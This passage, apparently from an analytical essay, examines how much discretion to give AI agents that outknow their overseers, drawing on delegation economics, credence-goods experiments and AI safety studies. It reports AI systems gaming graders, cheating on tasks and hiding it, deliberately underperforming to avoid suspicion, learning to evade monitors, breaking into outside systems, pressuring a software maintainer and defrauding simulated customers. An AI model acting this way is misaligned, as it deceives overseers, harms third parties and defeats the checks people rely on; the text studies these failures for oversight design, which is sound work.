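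Capability affected the models' ability to use a bias much more than their actual behavior. When the researchers told each model how many bands the theory predicts, the reasoning models stated a correct band in 20% to 99% of messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models almost never did. In a separate check, the reasoning models correctly stated both sides' ideal actions 91% of the time, compared with 65% for the other models. Most of that difference came from Llama, and without it the other models scored about 84%.

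The stronger models' honesty is only partly reassuring, because vagueness would not have benefited them. The program learned what each model's messages meant, so a model that revealed everything lost only the square of its bias, and one that reported in bands lost more. Hasani Balyani and colleagues say they cannot tell what the models would do if vagueness benefited them. The experiment also cannot show whether capable models have larger biases of their own, because the researchers chose and announced the bias.

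### One model over the course of its training

Højmark and colleagues come closer to measuring a model's own bias. They studied o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, at several points in its reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader scores the attempts. The model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, nobody can tell from the model's behaviour which it has learned.

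To separate them, the researchers took two copies of one version of the model and trained them further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of computer code and the developers preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. Any difference in how the two copies then behave shows whose preferences the model follows. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have worked less well, because a capable model may recognise the test and answer accordingly.

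The method worked on models that the researchers had deliberately trained to please a particular authority. It also showed that later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers, on average across 14 coding tests. When the documents put users, developers and an invented European law in conflict, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training.

Another test gave the model a choice between completing a task and keeping a promise to be honest.

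| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two columns grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it thought honesty would score well, so a developer who tested it only under those conditions would have concluded that training had improved it.

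This is the best evidence here that bias can grow with capability, but we can't estimate the exponent from it, because a nearly fivefold increase in sensitivity to the grader doesn't mean that b grew fivefold, and the researchers did not measure how much the model's expertise grew. They tested a single training run, mainly on coding tasks, using versions without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests.

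### Which traits training spreads

A later paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), tries to explain why reinforcement learning would have this effect. It simulates a simple learner whose reward depends only on the quality of its actions. Some actions also carry a trait that the reward ignores. The trait becomes more common when it tends to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tends to accompany bad ones. A model could therefore acquire a bias that no grader intended to reward.

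Varied training may be especially likely to make a model focus on what its grader rewards. If a developer trains a model on 1,000 tasks of ten kinds, the model can practise the tricks for each kind about a hundred times. If every task is of a different kind, it can practise each kind's tricks only once, but it can practise working out what the grader rewards a thousand times. *Physics of RL* models this with simple equations, in which enough variety in training can make thinking about reward dominant even if the model initially does it very rarely.

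*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, generalises the idea. It develops a mathematical account of which training pressures make a trait more common, and checks it on real training runs. The account predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

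If developers make models more capable by training them on more varied tasks, bias and expertise could grow together. But variety also favours harmless general skills. A commenter on *Physics of RL* gave the example of arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with pleasing a grader. The starting point matters too. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* examines "rich-get-richer" effects, in which behaviour that is already common when reinforcement learning begins gains a growing advantage. Developers who instil good behaviour early enough might therefore prevent a bias from taking hold, so bias could differ between developers as well as between levels of capability.

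### Cheating rates across models

Comparisons of finished models do not show bias rising steadily with capability. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using.

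| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, and Gemini 4 Neon belongs to a newer generation than Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the rate of cheating depended only on capability and rose with it, the order would look very different. But the companies train their models differently, and those with the strongest models may work hardest to prevent cheating.

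Other tests give a less favourable picture of strong models. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had caught all five leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model would attempt. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test, but that test and AISI's measure different things, so the results do not show that OpenAI fixed the problem.

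A cheating rate also differs from b because it records how often an agent goes wrong, while b measures how far. Suppose that an agent made the worst possible decision in 0.8% of cases and the right one in the rest. In the model of a hostile agent with no limits, the principal's expected loss at L = 10 would be 0.47, compared with 0.01 for an agent with a constant bias of 0.1. (Deleting a colleague's file is much less serious than the worst possible decision, so this comparison exaggerates the danger of a low cheating rate.)

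Above all, testers can count only the cheating they recognise. Cawley (2026) reports on Gray Swan's results under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. It is reasonable to treat minor cheating as a warning, but passing minor tests does not show that a model is safe with important work. A model that seeks the grader's approval should also score well if it knows that the testers disapprove of cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite an incident in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

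Efforts to stop cheating can make this problem worse. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) explains that penalising the cheating a monitor catches can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses. The paper proposes confining what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this also prevented some cheating that the monitors could not detect. A low rate of detected cheating could therefore mean that a developer removed the bias, or only the part that monitors can detect.

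### How to measure the exponent

None of these studies estimates a. An experiment that did so would need decisions whose right answers the evaluators know, but which the agent believes nobody will ever check. For example, an AI could estimate a drug's effects from patient records after a trial of the drug had finished but before anyone published its results. The evaluators would have the results, and a separate group without them would play the principal.

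Evaluators would also need to distinguish bias from ordinary mistakes. They could make two copies of the agent and use invented documents, like those of Højmark and colleagues, to convince one that someone will check its decisions and the other that nobody will. Both copies should make the same honest mistakes, so any systematic difference between their decisions would be bias that appears only when the agent believes nobody will check. This test would miss a bias that affected both copies equally, but evaluators could look for that by comparing the decisions with the right answers.

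They would then repeat the experiment with more and less capable agents, measuring the expertise gap each time as the range of answers the principal considered possible. If the gap grew tenfold, the bias would stay the same if a were 0, grow tenfold if a were 1, and grow about 32-fold if a were 1.5. Even a rough measurement could distinguish these cases.

The evaluators should also read some of the decisions themselves. Hasani Balyani and colleagues first scored the messages in their study with a program that misread GPT-5.5's correct bands as nearly uninformative. The researchers found the error only by reading the messages, because the program's own checks had missed it.

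A good estimate from moderate gaps in expertise might still be of little use for extreme ones. Suppose the experiment showed that a was between 0.7 and 1.1. At L = 10, the agent's best share would be between 75% and 90%, so the principal could choose a figure in the middle without losing much. At L = 1,000, the best share could be anywhere from 60% to 97%, even if the same exponent still applied. Nobody could check whether it did, because nobody would have the right answers at a gap that large.

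## Whether the principal can describe what it permits

When ministers cap the interest rate at 5.5%, they know which decisions they are allowing and what each would lead to. If the right rate is 5%, a rate of 5.5% gives them a loss of 0.25 and has no other consequences. The standard models of limited discretion all assume that the principal, though it does not know the state, can list the permitted decisions and work out what each would lead to in every state. A hospital that let an AI design new treatments might be unable to list the treatments it was permitting or work out what they would do.

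### When one answer gives away the rest

Holmström's agent knows only one thing that the principal does not, so ministers who see the Bank choose 3.5% can work out that the right rate is 3%. Callander (2008), in *A Theory of Policy Expertise*, calls such expertise invertible, because a single recommendation can turn a layperson into an expert. Much real expertise is not invertible. A patient who learns which treatment her doctor would choose does not learn what all the others would do.

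In Callander's alternative, an irregular path links policies to outcomes. *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments* (Aybas and Callander, 2024) models this path as a Brownian motion, a jagged random curve like a chart of share prices. The principal knows the curve's average slope, its roughness and the outcome of the current policy, but only the expert knows the curve itself. A principal who learns the outcome of one policy therefore learns something about similar policies but little about distant ones.

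Suppose, using invented figures, that a patient's blood pressure is 20 points too high. The possible treatments lie along a line that starts from the current one, and each step along it lowers the pressure by 10 points on average, with a variance of 100. The doctor worries about patients fainting, so she wants the pressure to end up 4 points above the patient's ideal. She recommends the first treatment on the line that achieves this, and the patient knows she chooses this way.

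If every step lowered the pressure by exactly 10 points, the patient could reach the ideal by going 0.4 of a step further. Because the path is irregular, going x steps further gives an expected loss of (4 − 10x)² + 100x, where the last term is the added variance. The loss is 16 when x is zero and rises with x, so the patient does best by following the recommendation. If the doctor aimed for 10 points above the ideal, the loss would be (10 − 10x)² + 100x, which falls from 100 to 75 when the patient goes half a step further. The patient would then overrule her, and a doctor who expected this would stop recommending her first choice.

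In this example, the principal accepts the expert's favourite option when the bias b is at most 5 points. Aybas and Callander show that the general limit is σ²/(2|µ|), where µ is the average slope and σ² is the variance per step. Within that limit, the outcome is the same as under full delegation, and the principal loses b². In Crawford and Sobel's game, by contrast, advice does increasingly worse than delegation as the bias grows.

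This also means the principal doesn't need to promise to leave the agent's decision alone. Holmström's principal must promise not to correct decisions it can see are too high, whereas the patient can see that the pressure will be too high but doesn't know which treatment would fix it. Callander applies this to legislatures. On a simple issue, a legislature could use an agency's choice to work out a better one, so its promise not to interfere would not be credible. He concludes that legislatures can delegate only sufficiently complex issues, and finds this consistent with anecdotal evidence.

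Greater complexity makes the principal accept more bias. If the variance per step were 400 instead of 100, a patient without a doctor would stay on the current treatment, 20 points above the ideal. She would follow a doctor who aimed for 19 points above it. That fits the uncertainty principle, but the patient gains very little from the doctor's expertise and obeys only because she has no better option.

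Limits on the range of options also work differently. Holmström's cap helps because the principal knows that decisions above it are too high on average. In the irregular-path model, as long as the principal follows the expert's advice, both sides do better with a longer list of options, because it is more likely to contain one that achieves what the expert wants. With a short list, sometimes no option reaches the expert's preferred outcome, and then both sides want the one that comes closest. Aybas and Callander find that because the principal can't tell when this has happened, it may follow even an expert whose bias is above the usual threshold, provided the list is short enough and the expert's preferred outcome is better than the current one.

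An expert can also strengthen its position by describing the alternatives. *The Power of Referential Advice* (Callander, Lambert and Matouschek, 2021) shows that when the decision-maker can verify the expert's claims, well-chosen facts about other options dissuade the decision-maker from choosing them.

People may not behave as these calculations predict. In the experiment in *Learning from Others* (2015), participants responded to Brownian uncertainty but departed from the best choices in important ways, particularly when the situation was more complex. The theory also depends on the patient knowing the doctor's aims. If the doctor might be hostile, the recommended treatment could be the worst on the line, and the patient could not tell from general knowledge of the path.

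### Options the principal has never heard of

In Callander's model, the principal knows what the policies are but not what most of them would do. Hanson's critics complained that agency models usually assume the principal knows all the options, and so leave out actions the principal didn't foresee. Economists have a small literature on such cases, which they call unawareness. Being unaware of an option means never having thought of it, which is different from thinking it unlikely.

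Most of these models make the agent the unaware party, whereas with a superhuman agent it would be the principal. In von Thadden and Zhao (2012), *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, an employer may prefer a contract that leaves a worker ignorant of some possible actions. Telling the worker about them would widen the worker's choices, but the employer would then have to pay for incentives to keep the worker from choosing the wrong ones.

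*Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2024) studies that reversed case. The agent knows every feasible action, while the principal knows only some and can permit only those it can describe. Before learning the state, the agent decides which further actions to reveal. The principal then chooses which actions to permit, and the agent picks one of them after learning the state.

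In one of Auster and Pavoni's applications, a procurement manager buys from a list of approved products. Suppose the right machine for a job costs between £2 million and £6 million, with every price equally likely, and the manager always wants to spend £500,000 more than head office would. A fully informed head office would permit everything up to £5.5 million, as in the interest-rate example. Their formula implies that the manager should keep quiet about every machine priced between about £5.09 million and £5.91 million.

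Head office then has to decide whether to permit the machine at £5.91 million. The decision matters only when the right price is above £5 million. Right prices in that range average £5.5 million, midway between £5.09 million and £5.91 million, so head office is willing to permit the machine. The manager therefore gets a machine that a fully informed head office would have forbidden. The expected loss rises from 0.208 to 0.236, which removes about two-thirds of the cap's benefit. If head office already knew of the £5.5 million machine, the manager would gain nothing by hiding anything.

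Auster and Pavoni also collected reports from about 1,400 retail investors in Italy, whose advisers know more products than they do. As the model predicts, less knowledgeable investors said their advisers had offered them fewer products, and more extreme ones.

An agent sometimes wants to inform the principal. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2023) examines a principal that has overlooked events that affect the agent's costs. All agents disclose events that would raise their costs, but they do not fully disclose events that would lower them. For example, a builder will mention soft ground that makes a job more expensive but may not mention a cheaper way to lay foundations.

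Even with hidden machines, head office loses less than the 0.25 it would lose under full delegation, and much less than the 1.33 from deciding alone. Its unawareness does limited damage here because it permits only machines it can name. If it listed forbidden machines instead, the manager could buy anything missing from the list and would have no reason to mention it. A company that gives an AI agent access to its computers faces the same choice between listing the commands the agent may run and listing those it may not.

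Head office might try to avoid the problem with a general description, such as "any machine up to £5.5 million". Auster and Pavoni warn that whether such a description helps depends on details the principal doesn't know about. A machine that nobody at head office has heard of might cost £5.4 million but be dangerous to operate.

They prefer a clause that lets the agent propose new options after it has learned the state. The principal can still refuse, and under certain conditions the clause always makes the principal better off for a given initial disclosure. But it also gives the agent a reason to withhold options at first and reveal each one when that suits the agent. An unaware principal infers less from a proposal than a fully informed one would, because it cannot think of what the agent might have proposed instead, so it accepts many proposals, which benefits both sides.

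### Asymmetric understanding

In Auster and Pavoni's model, head office fully understands each machine as soon as the manager mentions it. The Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier considers an agent whose reasons people could not follow even if it tried to explain them. He calls this asymmetric understanding in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), a paper for the August meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole.

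He starts by defining understanding. Someone understands a thing, for a given question, if a deeper correct account of how it works would not change their answer. The question has to specify how much error is acceptable and under which changes in circumstances the answer must still hold. Understanding between two parties is asymmetric when one understands, in this sense, how the other will respond, while the other's best account of the first fails the same test and is therefore systematically wrong.

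Brunnermeier extends the idea to groups. A society can understand something that no single member does if its members together understand all the parts and trustworthy institutions connect what they know. He worries about AI that understands more than society as a whole does.

Aspirin shows that a society can understand something without knowing how it works. Companies sold it from 1899, but scientists did not explain its mechanism until 1971. The explanation didn't change what doctors prescribed, so by Brunnermeier's definition society already understood aspirin for the question that mattered. But aspirin's effects are stable, and it can't adapt to a trial or fabricate evidence about itself, whereas an AI agent might do both.

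His other example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the Korean champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake, and its value became clear only later. At the time, the experts misread a position that AlphaGo had evaluated correctly. That asymmetry disappeared once they understood why the move worked.

Under ordinary asymmetric information, both sides share the same concepts. Two traders may disagree about whether the central bank will raise rates because they have seen different figures, but both know what a rise is, and each could in principle tell the other everything relevant. Under asymmetric understanding, the agent's decision rule is hidden from the principal, and it may be impossible to explain using concepts the principal has.

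Brunnermeier argues that two standard remedies then stop working. The first, monitoring, assumes that an auditor can interpret what an audit finds. The second, rewarding honest reporting, rests on a theorem called the revelation principle. Under this theorem, anything a principal could achieve with a complicated scheme it could also achieve by asking the agent what it knows and making honesty the agent's best policy. But in Brunnermeier's view, an AI agent has no fixed private fact of the usual kind to report, and its explanation of a decision is only cheap talk because it comes from the same opaque process as the decision.

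The experiments of Hasani Balyani and colleagues do little to answer this, because their language models gave very informative advice but only about a single number that both sides understood. The work of Højmark and colleagues is a better reply. They learned something about whose approval o3 was seeking without asking it or reading its reasoning, which suggests that people can sometimes find out what an agent is trying to achieve even when they cannot follow how it decides. Brunnermeier himself says that explainability is a matter of degree, and that people can test a model's stated reasons by varying its inputs or examining its internal workings. His Go example also shows that an asymmetry can be temporary, although the rules of Go never change and everyone could see who won.

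### Blunt rules and a human fallback

Brunnermeier's policy advice concerns financial regulators and central banks, which have to set limits for AI traders they did not hire. He argues that regulation has moved for two decades towards finely tuned rules, such as capital requirements that depend on detailed measures of a bank's risk. Such rules work only if the regulator understands how the market will respond. A trader that understands the regulator better than the regulator understands it can exploit each extra detail.

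Brunnermeier therefore recommends simple, strict rules. Such rules restrict good and bad risks alike, and he admits that adopting them is a retreat. In support, he cites work by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who found that a principal who is unsure which actions an agent can take, and wants protection against the worst case, does best with a simple contract that pays the agent a fixed share of output.

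He would also split markets into one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. This would make markets less efficient in normal times, but people could keep trading if the AI venue failed, and would keep the skills to do so. A kill switch is of little use without such a fallback, because turning off AI traders that supply most of a market's liquidity could cause the crash it was meant to prevent.

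Requiring a person to approve large trades has a similar weakness. If regulators require approval too rarely, the AI acts unchecked when it matters most, and if they require it too often, people rubber-stamp everything. Even at the right frequency, approval by someone who cannot understand the trade provides a person to hold liable but does not restore control.

Brunnermeier calls his discussion of economic theory exploratory and his policy proposals speculative. He expects the benefits of AI in finance to outweigh the risks, and describes a bad scenario so that authorities can prepare for it. He has no formal model of delegation under asymmetric understanding and lists one as future work, so he gives reasons for blunt limits but doesn't say how tight they should be.

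According to Callander's model, a principal that cannot work out the alternatives should follow the expert, while Brunnermeier advises it to impose crude limits. The difference comes mostly from their assumptions about the agent's aims. Callander's principal knows how far the expert's aims differ from its own, while Brunnermeier's cannot verify the AI's aims at all.

Blunt limits also have to apply to something measurable, so they may miss harm that the measure leaves out. Brunnermeier describes an AI trader that must keep a standard measure of risk below a set level. The measure ignores how large the rarest losses would be, so the trader may find strategies that nobody thought to forbid, which stay within the limit while building up exposure to those losses.

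### Side effects that nobody listed

A small addition to Holmström's model shows how much such surprises matter. This calculation is not from the literature. Suppose every decision the agent makes has a side effect of size m that the principal did not list, and that this adds m² to the principal's usual loss. When the principal decides alone, it uses familiar options that have no such side effect.

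The principal loses b² − 4b³/(3L) + m² under the best cap and L²/12 if it decides alone. With a bias of 0.1 and a gap of 1, these losses are 0.0087 + m² and 0.083, so delegation is better as long as m is below 0.27. With a gap of 10 and the same bias, m can be as high as 2.9. For wide gaps the limit is close to 0.29L, which is also the highest bias at which full delegation beats deciding alone.

If only one decision in a hundred has the side effect, the tolerable size is ten times larger, or about 29 at a gap of 10, assuming the principal can survive a side effect that large.

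On one reading, these figures support giving the agent more discretion. A principal that knows very little loses so much by deciding alone that it should accept large surprises from an agent that knows a lot. People with fatal illnesses reason this way when they volunteer for experimental drugs.

But a wider gap may also produce larger surprises. The table shows what happens if m is 0.1 when L is 1 and then grows with the gap.

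| Expertise gap L | Largest tolerable side effect | Side effect if it grows in proportion to L | Side effect if it grows as L^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 29 | 10 | 100 |

With proportional growth, delegation is worthwhile at every gap, but with the faster growth it is worse than deciding alone once L exceeds about 8. A growing bias never makes the best cap worse than deciding alone, because the principal can lower the cap until the agent has no freedom left. Narrowing the range does not help with a side effect that comes with every permitted decision, so the principal has to take the decision back or allow only methods whose effects it already knows.

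Surprises might grow slowly if side effects behave like outcomes on Callander's path. The variance of an outcome on that path is proportional to its distance from the current policy, so its typical deviation grows only with the square root of the distance. If the agent also moved away from familiar decisions in proportion to the gap, m would be only 1 at L = 100, far below the limit of 29.

The size of side effects also depends on what the agent wants, though that reasoning treats them as accidents. Suppose each decision can be carried out in many ways, with side effects anywhere between zero and some maximum. An agent that cares about side effects will avoid them. An indifferent agent will pick a method at random, and at L = 10 the principal can tolerate a maximum of about 5. If the agent seeks out the largest side effect, the tolerable maximum falls to 2.9. A more capable agent will also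 have methods that no human has, which Herrmann and colleagues call reach, so the maximum is likely to rise.

Two incidents that Brunnermeier recounts support this second reading. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its models had found a previously unknown software flaw during a cybersecurity test, used it to reach the internet, and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while looking for the test's answers. A less capable model could not have found the flaw. In August, AISI reported 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. In both cases the testers had removed or weakened the usual safeguards, so the incidents show what capable agents can do rather than how often they do it in ordinary use.

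The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agent, because a principal's own decisions also have side effects it didn't list. Doctors prescribed thalidomide to pregnant women before anyone knew that it caused birth defects. Delegation should depend on how much larger the surprises from the agent's decisions are than those from the principal's own, which the principal can estimate only if it eventually notices both.

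## What is lost when outcomes cannot be verified afterwards

The models of Crawford and Sobel and of Holmström do not use outcomes, so being unable to verify outcomes is not in itself a reason to give an agent less discretion. Ministers who knew the Bank's bias and the range of possible rates would choose the same cap whether they learned the right rate the next day or never learned it.

But ministers need a source for those numbers, and past results are the obvious one. A principal can also use results to reward good work, punish bad work and learn whom to trust.

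### What ministers could learn from results

The examples in this part and the next are new calculations, not results from the literature. Suppose ministers believe that the right rate lies between 2% and 6% and that the Bank wants a rate half a point higher than that. They cap the rate at 5.5%. They expect the Bank to choose rates of 2.5% or more and to hit the cap a quarter of the time. In fact, it never goes below 3% and hits the cap three-eighths of the time.

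Two explanations fit this record exactly. The economy may need higher rates than ministers thought, between 2.5% and 6.5%, or the Bank's bias may be larger than they thought, at a full point. Ministers should raise the cap to 6% in the first case and lower it to 5% in the second. Lowering the cap when they should have raised it doubles their expected loss from 0.21 to 0.42, and raising it when they should have lowered it increases the loss from 0.67 to 0.83.

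If ministers later found out what the right rates had been, they could work out the Bank's bias from a single decision below the cap, because the Bank would have set the rate too high by exactly that amount. Without knowing the right rates, they couldn't work it out even from a thousand decisions.

Ministers could not judge the Bank's competence from its choices either. Without a cap, an expert Bank with a bias of half a point would choose rates spread evenly between 2.5% and 6.5%. A Bank that knew nothing and picked rates at random from that range would produce the same kind of record. With that Bank, ministers would lose 2.92 per decision on average, more than twice the 1.33 they would lose by deciding alone.

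### Learning whether an agent is misaligned

Suppose a principal thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent is misaligned. It checks 50 past decisions, and each check has a 5% chance of exposing a misaligned agent and never flags an aligned one. A misaligned agent would pass all the checks only 7.7% of the time, so if the agent passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 0.85%. In the earlier model of a hostile agent, that would raise the best share of the range from 52% to 85% and cut the expected loss from 44% to 5% of the loss from deciding alone.

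Longer records could justify removing the limits altogether. At L = 10, the chance of hostility has to fall below the 1 in 5,800 calculated earlier, which takes about 126 clean checks. At L = 100, it must be a hundred times smaller, but that takes only about 90 more checks.

All this assumes that a misaligned agent risks exposure whenever the principal checks. If it misbehaves only where nobody can check, it passes every time, just as an aligned agent does. Clean checks then leave the chance that it is misaligned at 10%, whether there are 50 of them or 5,000.

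A principal will usually be unsure which sort of misaligned agent it might have. If it splits its 10% probability of misalignment equally between the careless sort and the careful sort, 50 clean checks lower the total to 5.6%. No number of checks can lower it below 5.3%, so the agent's best share never exceeds about 64%.

Unverifiable outcomes become a problem when the agent can tell beforehand which decisions nobody will ever be able to judge. Checking only a small share of decisions is not the problem, because a principal that inspects 50 decisions out of 5,000, chosen at random after the event, learns as much as it would from inspecting 50 out of 50.

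Punishment also fails when outcomes cannot be verified, because no penalty is large enough to deter an agent that has no chance of being caught. If the agent had a 5% chance of being caught, a penalty more than 20 times what it gains by cheating would deter it.

### Why a garage might treat a customer honestly

Markets for repairs and medical care have long had to cope with hidden quality. Economists already distinguished goods that buyers can judge before they buy, such as clothes, from those they can judge only afterwards, such as wine. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards, with repairs as their typical example.

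Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, set out a simple model of such markets. A customer has either a minor problem or a major one and does not know which. A cheap treatment fixes only the minor problem, while an expensive one fixes both. The expert can undertreat by giving the cheap treatment for a major problem, overtreat by giving the expensive one for a minor problem, or overcharge by billing for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

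A customer notices undertreatment because the car still doesn't work. But if a garage replaces an engine that only needed oil, the car runs and the customer is satisfied. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

In their model, either of two rules is enough to get customers the right treatment. The first is liability, which requires the expert to fix the problem. Suppose the two treatments cost the expert 2 and 6, and a repair is worth 10 to the customer. A liable expert has no reason to give the expensive treatment when the cheap one would work, since it can give the cheap one and bill for the expensive one. The customer therefore gets the right treatment but is sometimes overcharged.

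The other rule is verifiability, which in this literature means that the customer can prove which treatment he received. Asking the mechanic to put the old part in the boot of the car is one way to get such proof. The expert must then charge for what it actually did, and will prefer whichever treatment has the higher profit margin. If the prices are 6 and 10, the margin is 4 on both, and the expert gains nothing by choosing the wrong one. Customers can work this out from the price list, so an expert attracts them by setting equal margins. (The result also requires that customers are alike, that they stay with the expert who diagnoses them, and that an expert with nothing to gain from cheating is honest.)

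Liability depends on proving the result in court, so it is unavailable when nobody can judge the outcome. That also limits the liability rules that Catalini and colleagues recommend for AI companies. Verifiability needs only a record of what the expert did, which an AI agent's action log could provide. But earning the same margin on every service removes the temptation to cheat only if the expert cares about nothing but money. The Bank in Holmström's model likes high rates for their own sake, and ministers have no margin to equalise.

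### The market for repairs in the laboratory

Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, tested both rules on 936 students. Groups of four buyers and four sellers played 16 rounds, with the costs and values given above. Each buyer had an even chance of needing the expensive treatment, and could collect 1.6 points by staying out of the market. The researchers ran 16 versions of the game by switching four features on or off: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and buyers' ability to recognise sellers.

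The table shows the results without competition or recognisable sellers. Theory predicted no trade without a rule, and the full possible gains under any of the rules.

| Rule | Buyers who traded | Share of possible gains achieved | Undertreatment of buyers with a major problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18% | 53% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 16% | 60% |
| Liability | 82% | 84% | Impossible |
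| Both | 82% | 81% | Impossible |

Liability worked about as well as theory predicted, but verifiability had no effect. Sellers set equal margins in only about 4% of cases, and nearly all their other prices made the cheap treatment more profitable. The most common prices under verifiability were 6 and 8, which would have split the gains equally if sellers had been honest, but left them a margin of 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one.

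This is discouraging for a principal who cannot judge outcomes, because the rule that failed is the one that does not need them.

Competition lowered prices but did not make sellers more honest. Reputation did not help much either. When buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and neither rule applied, trade rose from 45% to 63% and overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment stayed about the same, at 56%.

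The buyers did respond to results. In the versions without liability, they bought again in the next round 57% of the time after a successful treatment and 32% of the time after undertreatment, so trade gradually declined. They should have left sooner, because they earned only about 1 point per round.

They could learn even that much only because the researchers told them their earnings after every round. Dulleck and colleagues mention another definition of credence goods, which covers qualities that buyers can hardly judge even after buying, such as whether a fishing boat caught its tuna without harming dolphins. Such buyers would have had no bad experiences to put them off. A principal with a superhuman agent may be more like the tuna buyer than the person with the broken car.

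Even without any rule, 27% of sellers gave every buyer the appropriate treatment in all 16 rounds, although cheating would have paid better. An agent with good aims does not need monitoring, but the buyers could not identify these sellers in advance.

### Language models in the same market

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a single-round version of the game, in which four sellers competed for four buyers, with people and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. When the model played both roles, in 40 simulated markets for each set of conditions, every buyer entered the market if there was liability and none did if there wasn't.

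People trusted each other more than they trusted the model. About two-thirds of human buyers approached a human seller even with no rule in force, but only 44% to 50% approached the model. They were right to be wary, because the model, instructed to maximise the seller's earnings, always gave the cheap treatment and charged for the expensive one. Four human sellers earned 3.2 points between them, while sellers represented by the model earned between 5.2 and 10, depending on what data it had seen. Human buyers did correspondingly worse when the model represented the seller.

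Erlei then let human sellers delegate their decisions to the model and choose its objective, and a large majority did. Markets with no rule achieved 74% of the possible income when buyers could see the chosen objective and 52% when they could not. Buyers went to sellers who had told the model to maximise the two sides' combined payoff. Knowing the agent's objective partly made up for being unable to check its work.

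In this experiment, buyers could rely on the stated objective because the researchers had put it in the prompt and the model mostly followed it. A more capable system might pursue a different objective from the stated one. Højmark and colleagues had to train two copies of o3 on invented documents to find out whose approval the model was seeking.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) repeated the simulations with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in both roles. They ran 600 single-round markets, then markets that lasted 16 rounds. For the 16-round markets without verifiability, the table shows how often sellers undertreated buyers with a major problem, next to the 2011 human results with competing sellers.

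| Sellers | Buyers cannot recognise sellers | Buyers can recognise sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Humans (2011) | 73% | 64% |
| GPT-5.1 with no stated objective | 99.8% | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise its own payoff | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to care only about fairness | 2% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 told to maximise the combined payoff | 6% | 3% |

The sellers' objective mattered far more than whether buyers could recognise them, partly because buyers looked at prices and returned to sellers who had cheated them. When self-interested sellers were recognisable, a group of four buyers earned $55 over the whole game but would have earned $102 by staying out. These buyers could see their past payoffs and still returned, and a principal that ignores results in this way loses nothing when results become unavailable.

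GPT-5.1 was prompted to play a participant in an experiment and find a strategy, so its near-universal cheating is poor evidence of how it treats real customers. Comparing the rows of the table is more informative, because only the stated objective differs between them.

### Testing an agent that cannot recognise a test

A principal that cannot verify real outcomes might instead test the agent on similar tasks to which the principal knows the answers. An agent that recognises the tests will behave well whatever its aims, so the tests are worthless. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study a principal that can hide which tasks are tests by running fresh copies of the AI, with no memory of one another, on tests that look exactly like the real task.

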